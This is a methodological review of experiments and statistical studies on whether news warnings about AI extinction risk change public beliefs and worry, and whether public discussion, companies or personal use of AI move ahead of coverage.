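Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses (put them on record before collecting the data), so they couldn't decide afterwards which results to present as predictions.

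Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. To keep the headlines consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of *The New York Times*.

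Participants then rated catastrophes, immediate harms and benefits. In February they rated whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. In May they rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and in June they rated all three. The catastrophe headlines had these effects:

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
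| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

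The P values allow for the number of tests, since Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses.

An effect of 0.28 would result if 28 of every 100 people moved up one step on the five-point scale and the rest did not change. That is a clear effect for five headlines, but it depends on the scale. On the ten-point scale in June, the effect was about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was not significant after the adjustment.

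The capability question is also ambiguous. Participants judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, and someone can believe that AI could wipe out humanity without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first study, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact. But the effect sizes their article reports for catastrophe all concern capability, so they don't measure how much the headlines changed the probability people gave to a catastrophe.

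### Did warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. The complaint rests on the idea, common in agenda-setting research, that people can attend to only a few issues at once, so one issue gains attention at the expense of others. If the complaint were right, people who had just read about extinction should have rated bias and misinformation as less serious than the control group did.

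In February, by contrast, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18, about two-thirds as much as the ratings for catastrophe. The headlines may have made AI seem more dangerous in general, with only part of the effect specific to catastrophe.

The best evidence that warnings of catastrophe distract from immediate harms came in May, when the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, a change that narrowly missed significance. The June study did not replicate this fall. Its estimate was +0.11, and the unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. Whichever headlines they had seen, participants in June also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic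 Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

This agrees with Grunewald's finding that searches about existential risk probably did not displace searches about current harms. But ratings are a weak test of whether dangers compete for attention, because people can give every danger a high score. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank the outcomes, which forces a trade-off, but the article uses the ratings to test for distraction.

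Stories about AI catastrophe also compete with stories about immediate harms for space in the news. A newspaper that gives a page to extinction can't use it for a story about biased hiring software. The control group saw no headlines, so comparing it with the catastrophe group shows the effect of adding catastrophe stories. To estimate the effect of replacing stories about immediate harms with stories about catastrophe, we would have to compare the group that saw only catastrophe headlines with the group that saw only headlines about immediate harms.

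### Real articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory used real news items instead of rewritten headlines. In its first study, it recruited ten groups of 50 people from the United States and the Netherlands and showed each group an article or video about the danger from AI. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after seeing the item. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

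In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with seven more groups of 50 Americans. It also asked how concerned they were, from 0 to 10, and again asked them to name three possible causes of extinction after showing them the item. It counted a person's awareness as increased if they added AI to their list or moved it up.

| Item | Awareness increased | Rise in average estimate (points) | Rise in concern (0–10) |
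|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| TIME, article by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| TIME, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | – | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video | about 30% | 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets have more effect. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. But each group saw a different item, so the outlet's reputation is only one possible explanation. The Fox News video, for example, was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, while Yudkowsky predicted in his article that everyone would die.

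Groups of 50 are also too small for a reliable ranking. Two groups would have to differ by about 19 percentage points in awareness for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. *The Economist* and Fox News differed by 22 points, but a gap that large is more likely to occur by chance between the highest and lowest of seven groups than between two groups chosen in advance. The ranking isn't consistent across the other measures either, since the Fox News video raised estimates about as much as *The Economist* did.

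A few people can also move the average a lot. If five people in a group of 50 went from 10% to 90% and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 8 points. The Observatory found smaller changes in the median for four of the seven items, including CNN's, and thought a few very high answers might explain some of the larger rises in the average.

The more basic problem is what psychologists call experimenter demand. Participants estimated the chance of extinction, saw a warning about extinction, and estimated the chance again, so they could easily guess what the study was about. Some may have raised their answer because they thought the researchers expected it, or because leaving it unchanged would suggest that they hadn't paid attention.

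But demand effects can't have influenced everyone, because many people didn't mention AI even when the study's purpose was obvious. In *The Economist*'s group, 48% showed no increase in awareness. Only about 12% of participants across the seven groups had listed AI beforehand, so probably at least a third of *The Economist*'s group left AI off their list minutes after reading an article about how to stop it going rogue.

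### Why a comparison group matters

The Observatory had no control group, so it couldn't tell how much people's answers would have changed without a warning. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, show how misleading it can be to simply compare answers before and after reading. They tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views and found that it hardly did. To check that reading could change views at all, they gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of warnings about AI, including excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks and a *New York Times* article about Hinton leaving Google. Another 718 people read neutral texts about language models or recommendation systems.

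The average view of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale among people who read the warnings, and rose by about 0.10 among people who read neutral text. The warnings therefore lowered it by about 0.50 points relative to the neutral text. Measuring only the change among people who read the warnings would have understated the effect by about a fifth.

The warnings that Hou and colleagues tested probably made people more worried about losing control of AI than they would otherwise have been. Agreement with statements about losing control fell by 0.14 points among people who read the warnings, but by 0.29 to 0.75 points among people who read neutral texts. The statements used after the reading were more extreme than those used before it, and one claimed that humans might no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Simply comparing people's answers before and after the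 warnings would therefore have wrongly suggested that the warnings reduced fear.

The Observatory repeated the same questions, so it avoided this error. But answers can also change because people reconsider them or forget what they said. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from the research group AI Impacts, describes an informal 2024 test that gave each participant one of eleven arguments that AI might threaten humanity. One was a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It still did better than two of the real arguments at getting people to raise their estimate of the risk, and participants rated it the third most compelling.

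The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 points, much less than the Observatory's 6.8. About 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The arguments were shorter than most news items, which may explain the smaller effect. Many participants may also have heard them already by 2024.

Randomised studies with a proper control group do find an effect, though. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student who posted the results as Johanna assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI risk, which were frightening, hopeful about reducing the risk, or a combination of the two. In the control group, 2% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 6 people compared with 27, a difference very unlikely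 to be due to chance.

All three articles also raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Johanna warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so the less central results need replication.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, reports surveys of the audience before and after a lecture at Harvard University in March 2026. The lecture gave people much longer exposure to the argument than a headline could. Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

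About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares describe this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range.

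The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer in order, so one person moving up a range could raise it by 20 points. This would happen if 44 people were above 60% before the event and 45 were above it afterwards. In fact, 29 people moved up and 6 moved down.

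Newcomers to the subject moved the most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this if people learn from new arguments, since those who already know the arguments have little left to learn. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read articles about the risk also showed only a minor trend toward concern, which was too weak to establish an effect. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people whose views had just changed may have underestimated how much they had known. That would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and the rest.

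The audience was also unusual because its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People who come to such a talk may be more open to its argument than the general public. But the public also has more newcomers, whose estimates changed the most at Harvard. We can't tell from this event which difference matters more.

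Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the average change among the 89 would be too high. The study had no comparison group. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates after hearing a speaker argue for them.

### Counterarguments and expert warnings

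News reports often include a sceptic, and counterarguments made a large difference in AI Impacts' experiment. In the first round, each argument appeared with counterarguments underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose slightly on average.

Only 40 people took part in that first round, but the result is the opposite of what Mazur's hypothesis about balanced coverage predicts. At Harvard, estimates rose despite the counterarguments, but the speaker there could answer them. News stories that end with a sceptical quotation usually leave it unanswered.

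The argument from expert opinion did worst in AI Impacts' test. News coverage of catastrophe relies on this argument most, since the typical story reports a warning from a prominent researcher or company head. One reader of the results pointed to the wording, which gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. Participants' average estimate had started at 24%, so some may have lowered theirs to match the experts'. The May 2023 statement gave no figure and might have had a different effect.

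Who issues the warning may matter too. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report by the consultancy Engagious, found that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. This fits the political split in YouGov's polls on extinction.

Making a danger seem closer doesn't necessarily make people more worried. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment that told people job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those given later ones. Job losses are familiar, so people may already have had firm views, like the better-informed part of the Harvard audience.

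In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to choose the most and least compelling messages about AI from sets of four, drawn from 18 messages on six themes. Respondents found messages about jobs and children the most compelling and those about existential risk the least. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is a poor theme for mobilizing the public. However, this method only compares messages with one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six are effective. Comparisons with control groups in the other experiments are better evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe have any effect.

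### How long the effect lasts

None of these experiments on AI catastrophe followed up with people days or weeks later, and the Observatory called for studies that do. The best available guide to whether the effects last is research on other subjects. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion pieces on policy or none. The pieces moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month.

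According to the World Economic Forum (2018), the gap between readers and the control group narrowed by about half in the first 10 days, then changed little up to day 30. If estimates of extinction risk behaved the same way, and if the Observatory's full 6.8-point rise was real, about 3.4 points would remain after 10 days.

*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes three reasons why effects fade. People may first give the answers they think the researchers want and feel no such pressure later, in which case part of any rise in concern was never a change of mind. They may also forget the information, or come across opposing arguments in the following weeks. A follow-up survey would help to show how much of the Observatory's result came from participants trying to please the researchers, because they would have less reason to do so a month later.

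The results from the opinion pieces may not apply to warnings of AI catastrophe, because those pieces argued for policies that people could support or oppose. A reader who raises their estimate of the chance of extinction from 5% to 12% has no obvious reason to think about the number again. Repeated coverage might sustain the higher estimate, but the AI experiments exposed people to warnings only once.

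### From the experiment to ordinary news

Experiments measure how a warning affects people who have to read it, but in ordinary life most people can skip it, and those who do may be the ones it would affect most. If the Harvard pattern holds more widely, newcomers change their minds most readily, but they are also less likely to click on an article about AI risk than people who already follow the subject. An experiment that makes everyone read the article would then overstate the effect of publishing it. King and colleagues avoided this problem by experimenting with real publication, but their experiment did not cover AI.

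People also see warnings of AI catastrophe much less often in the news than in an experiment. In the sample described earlier, only 6.7% of North American stories about AI's risks and harms mentioned existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines about it in a single sitting. At the rate in the sample, someone would have to read about 75 stories about AI's risks and harms to come across five that mentioned it.

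Even a fairly large effect on readers can therefore be tiny in the whole population. Suppose a news item raises a reader's estimate of the chance of extinction by 7 percentage points, half of that lasts, and 4% of adults see such an item in a month. The national average would rise by 0.14 points (0.04 × 3.5). If a different 4% saw one every month for a year, and the remaining effect never faded, the rise would be about 1.7 points, which would be hard to detect in ordinary polls. A warning on every front page would reach many more people, but most of them would see only the headline.

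The experiments also mostly measured beliefs and stated worry rather than issue importance. At Harvard, the share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%, but participants did not have to rank AI against other issues. The Observatory's list of possible causes of extinction comes closer to measuring salience, though it compares AI only with dangers such as pandemics and asteroids, not with inflation or crime.

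If warnings of AI catastrophe led people to rank it as a more important problem, as Iyengar and colleagues found for news coverage of defense, that would be much more direct evidence of agenda-setting than a higher estimate of the risk. A reader could come away from an article convinced that the danger is real and might still rank AI well below the cost of living, as the poll that Jain reported suggests.

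## Do the public, the industry or personal experience move before the news?

In the experiments, researchers chose which warnings people saw, but in ordinary life editors choose them, and they may be responding to what the public is already discussing or to what AI companies announce. People may also form their views of AI by using it. Two statistical studies found some evidence that public discussion of AI comes before news coverage or political attention, but one measured discussion of ChatGPT, the other measured discussion of AI in general, and neither measured news coverage of AI catastrophe.

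### Social media and Chinese news about ChatGPT

Chen, Chen and Lu (2025), in *Buzz Across Borders*, studied how ChatGPT became a big story in China, where few people could use it. They counted daily mentions of it from 30 November 2022 to 30 November 2023 in four places:

- Chinese news: 30,061 posts by media accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network
- Chinese social media: 226,374 posts by all other Weibo accounts
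- English-language news from around the world: 71,457 articles
- Facebook, as a stand-in for social media outside China: 807,508 posts

They differenced each series and fitted a VAR to all four. After trying lags of one to ten days, they chose five, which scored best on an information criterion. They then ran Granger tests to see whether each of the other series helped predict Chinese news.

| Predictor of Chinese news | F | P value |
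|---|---|---|
| English-language news | 2.24 | 0.050 |
| Facebook posts | 2.92 | 0.013 |
| Other Weibo posts | 13.73 | below 0.001 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that all three influenced Chinese news. The result for English-language news is borderline and would not be significant after correcting for three tests. The Weibo result is much stronger and fits reverse agenda-setting. However, that test covered ten coefficients, and a single series with five lags has only five, so the result may reflect more than Weibo posts.

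A bigger problem is that Chen and colleagues report tests in only one direction. Chinese news may have predicted Weibo posts just as well, which would suggest a feedback loop or a common cause.

The same company announcements probably prompted both public posts and media coverage in the busiest two weeks, from 27 January to 9 February 2023. Baidu was announcing its own chatbot, ERNIE Bot, and one popular hashtag was about Microsoft adding ChatGPT to its search engine, Bing. Weibo users could have posted about these announcements at once, while media accounts kept returning to them for days. Media accounts also copied one another. Three of them published nearly the same post with the same video, so part of the growth in coverage came from other coverage.

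This study also defined the "public" loosely, as any Weibo account that didn't belong to a news organization, so a technology company's posts could have counted as public discussion.

The Chinese case shows that people can become very interested in an AI product without using it. China ranked first in the world for searches for "ChatGPT", although most people there would have known it only from the news, social media or acquaintances. But interest in a product doesn't imply fear of catastrophe. Chen and colleagues sorted the news by topic and found that only about 13% of the Chinese items were mainly about concerns, such as ethical and legal problems. Their Granger tests used mentions of every kind, not just those about concerns.

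### Public tweets, Congress and *The New York Times*

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether public discussion of AI leads American politicians to pay attention to it. Schiff used weekly counts from January 2017 to December 2019, well before ChatGPT, covering 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence.

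Schiff fitted a VAR with two weekly lags. Public tweets accounted for about 9% to 10% of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI, and *Times* coverage for 4% to 5%. Congress and the *Times* together explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in public tweets.

The study found no connection between *Times* coverage and public tweets about AI, which is its most relevant result for agenda-setting. In a separate analysis of changes within the same week, a one-standard-deviation rise in *Times* coverage went with 0.1% fewer public tweets about AI, and a similar rise in public tweets went with 0.9% more *Times* articles. Both figures are indistinguishable from zero, so the study supports neither agenda-setting nor reverse agenda-setting. But people who use #AI are mostly enthusiasts or professionals, who probably hear AI news before it reaches a general newspaper. People who never tweet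 about AI might depend on the *Times* much more.

Schiff also used keywords to identify tweets about innovation, ethics and competition between countries. The table gives the change in Congress's tweets in a week when public tweets on the same subject were one standard deviation higher:

| Subject | Change in Congress's tweets | P value |
|---|---|---|
| AI overall | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | +20.2% | 0.015 |
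| Ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | +3.7% | 0.733 |

The VAR gave a similar pattern. Schiff concludes that the public influenced Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but had no special influence on ethics. The ethics finding is uncertain because members of Congress together posted only about two tweets a week on AI ethics. With so few tweets, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the gap between 20% and 13% could be chance.

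The ethics keywords included "humanity", "human control" and "threat", so many tweets about AI wiping out humanity would have fallen into this group. But they also included "bias", "privacy" and "diversity", so a surge of concern about extinction could have gone unnoticed among tweets about facial recognition.

It is also doubtful that the public moved first. When Schiff used only public tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects shrank and were no longer significant. Most of the connection therefore arose within the same week, so neither these weekly data nor the VAR can show who tweeted first.

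Schiff points to a large asymmetry as a sign that influence ran mainly from the public to Congress. More public tweets went with 22.4% more tweets from Congress, while more tweets from Congress went with only 2.4% more from the public. But this asymmetry could appear even if neither group influenced the other. Suppose an erratic series, with a standard deviation equal to 100% of its average, has a correlation of 0.2 with a steady series, whose standard deviation is 10% of its average. When the steady series is one standard deviation higher, we would expect the erratic one to be 20% higher (0.2 × 100%). When the erratic series is one standard deviation higher, the steady one should be only 2% higher. Congress's six or seven tweets a week are bound to vary far more, relative to their average, than 31,000 public tweets. The evidence for a connection was about equally strong in both directions,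 with P values of 0.003 and 0.002.

Congress also became interested in AI ethics, with little sign that it was following these Twitter users. The share of its AI tweets that mentioned ethics grew from almost nothing to about half over the three years, while the public's share rose only from about 5% or 6% to 8%. Campaign groups, academics or the news may have influenced Congress more.

### Companies and academics as suppliers of AI stories

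Even when news coverage precedes public concern, someone else may have prompted the coverage. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen analyzed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets, years before ChatGPT. Most articles were tied to industry concerns, and more sources came from industry than from any other group. The outlets often repeated companies' claims about AI's future value.

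That finding describes an earlier period, when companies mostly expressed optimism. Since 2023, company heads have also issued warnings, including the extinction statement of that May and the calls for slower development in September 2026. The same few people can now launch a product one month and issue a warning the next, and reporters will cover both.

In Sweden, academics had the largest role in the opinion pages. Of the 74 opinion pieces about AI that Bruinsma and colleagues read, academics wrote 31, people in industry 15 and politicians 14. Academics were even more dominant on long-term risk, the category that includes extinction:

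| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academics together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-profit groups | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |

(The published rows for non-profit groups and politicians add up to slightly less than the totals given for them.)

One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the eleven pieces on long-term risk, and no computer scientist wrote any. A national count of catastrophe coverage can therefore depend heavily on how often one person writes for newspapers. But opinion pages invite outside contributors, so academics may have less influence on ordinary news. Bruinsma and colleagues also didn't measure whether these pieces changed readers' views.

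Older research by Sören Holmberg provides evidence that Swedish elites can lead the public on technology. He found that voters' opinions on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s followed those of party representatives, rather than the reverse.

If companies or academics supply both the events and the stories, news coverage may spread concern without being its source. Coverage may have played the same role with American politicians and climate change.

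This makes it hard to decide what a statistical model should include. Suppose every warning from a company head leads to exactly ten news stories. No model could then separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the stories. A researcher who included only stories would attribute any rise in worry to the news, and one who included only warnings would attribute it to the company heads. Both could be right, because the first is asking what would have happened if editors had ignored the warnings, and the second is asking what would have happened if the company heads had kept quiet. To answer the question about editors, the researcher would need other news, such as the Olympics, to crowd some of the warnings out of the coverage.

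### When different people join the discussion

Public discussion can also become more negative when more critical people join it, even if no one changes their mind. Suppose 100 people discuss ChatGPT in its first week and 60 of them like it. A month later another 100 join, and 30 of them like it. The share who like it falls from 60% to 45%.

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this happened on Twitter after ChatGPT's launch. They collected 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users from 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023, used a language model to label each one as positive, neutral or negative toward ChatGPT, and inferred users' occupations from their profiles. People in jobs that require more programming skill tended to join the discussion earlier. Those in jobs that require more writing skill joined later and were less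 likely to be positive, perhaps because ChatGPT could do part of their work.

The main evidence for the argument is that people who joined later were less positive on average, but the effect is small. On a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the average was about 0.001 lower for each day later that people joined, or roughly 0.06 lower over the two months. This is equivalent to 6 of every 100 people being negative instead of neutral.

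This does not show that the early users kept their opinions. Rauchfleisch and colleagues gave each user one average score for the whole period, so someone who went from delighted to alarmed would count as neutral. To rule out a change of mind, they would have to compare the same people's tweets in December and January. Latecomers may also have been more critical because of events before they joined. On 10 December, for example, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and many writers, editors and artists reacted angrily. Rauchfleisch and colleagues say their data can't establish causes.

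Even if they are right, news coverage may have contributed. A novelist who had never heard of ChatGPT in November could have read about it in a newspaper in January and then tweeted a complaint. Coverage would have made the discussion more negative by bringing in a critic, without changing anyone's mind.

Changes in who is posting are a serious problem for studies that use social media posts to represent the public, such as those by Schiff and by Chen and colleagues. They matter less for polls, because pollsters try to interview a similar cross-section of the population each time.

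### Using AI and fearing for one's job

People can learn about some AI risks at work. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. A summary of the poll by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), puts the figure at 13% in 2017. It also reports that 34% of those aged 18 to 44 were worried, compared with 19% of older people.

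Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults. If about 600 of them had jobs, and the 2025 poll was similar, chance would rarely produce a change of more than 5 points, or about 6 with weighting like YouGov's, so the rise is probably real. The interviews took place from 3 to 24 August, so the warnings of September 2026 can't have caused it.

Quinnipiac's polls also showed a growing expectation that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. These increases could reflect people seeing AI take over tasks at work or reading about layoffs, and neither pollster's trend can separate the two explanations.

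Comparing workers who use AI with those who don't can give a misleading picture of how experience affects fear. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that American employees who use AI are more likely to hold good jobs already. Suppose 15% of people in good jobs and 35% of people in worse jobs fear being replaced, whether or not they use AI. If 70% of users and 40% of non-users have good jobs, 21% of users and 27% of non-users will fear being replaced. Using AI would seem to reduce fear by 6 percentage points even though it had no effect.

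An experiment can avoid this problem by giving people access to AI. In one study, 1,041 British adults given ChatGPT did not become more afraid for their jobs. This counts against the idea that people become frightened simply by finding out what a chatbot can do. But trying a chatbot is only one kind of experience, and it doesn't teach people what they would learn from seeing their employer replace half their team with software.

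Swiss public opinion turned against AI around ChatGPT's launch. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared a survey of about 1,500 people before the launch with one of similar size afterwards. The share who found the use of AI in decisions "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. With samples that large, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points.

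The Swiss study and the British experiment measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. People might refuse to let AI decide on a loan or a medical treatment without fearing for their own jobs. Swiss residents also lived through everything that followed the launch, including months of news coverage, while the experiment changed only whether people had ChatGPT. If use alone has little effect, coverage becomes a more plausible explanation for the Swiss change, but so do talking with friends and seeing other people use AI.

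### Can experience explain worry about catastrophe?

People can see a colleague lose a job to AI, but they have no direct experience of AI destroying a civilization. Experience could still affect how much they worry about catastrophe by changing what they think AI can do. Someone who sees a chatbot write a working program in ten seconds may find it easier to believe that a later system could outwit its makers.

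Reaching that conclusion takes two steps, however. Using the chatbot can convince people that AI is more capable than they thought, but they also need a reason to believe that very capable AI could escape human control. Most people probably get that reason from a news story, a film or someone they know.

Experience and coverage may therefore have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose 20% of people who neither use AI nor read warnings about it are worried about catastrophe, compared with 22% of those who only use AI, 24% of those who only read warnings, and 36% of those who do both. Removing the warnings would reduce worry by 14 points among people who use AI but by only 4 points among the rest, so no single figure would describe how much worry the coverage caused.

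There is little polling evidence that using AI is enough to make people fear extinction. In YouGov's American polls, worry about extinction fell between 2023 and late 2024, while chatbots were spreading and improving. Experience could explain the later split between liberals and conservatives only if the two groups had used AI in very different ways or drawn different lessons from it.

Zucker's distinction implies that coverage should affect worry about catastrophe more than worry about jobs. But people can also get ideas about things they haven't experienced from sources other than the news. In surveys from 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023, a few Britons and Americans mentioned AI ending humanity or taking over. Many of them had probably seen *The Terminator* and may have got the idea from films like it.
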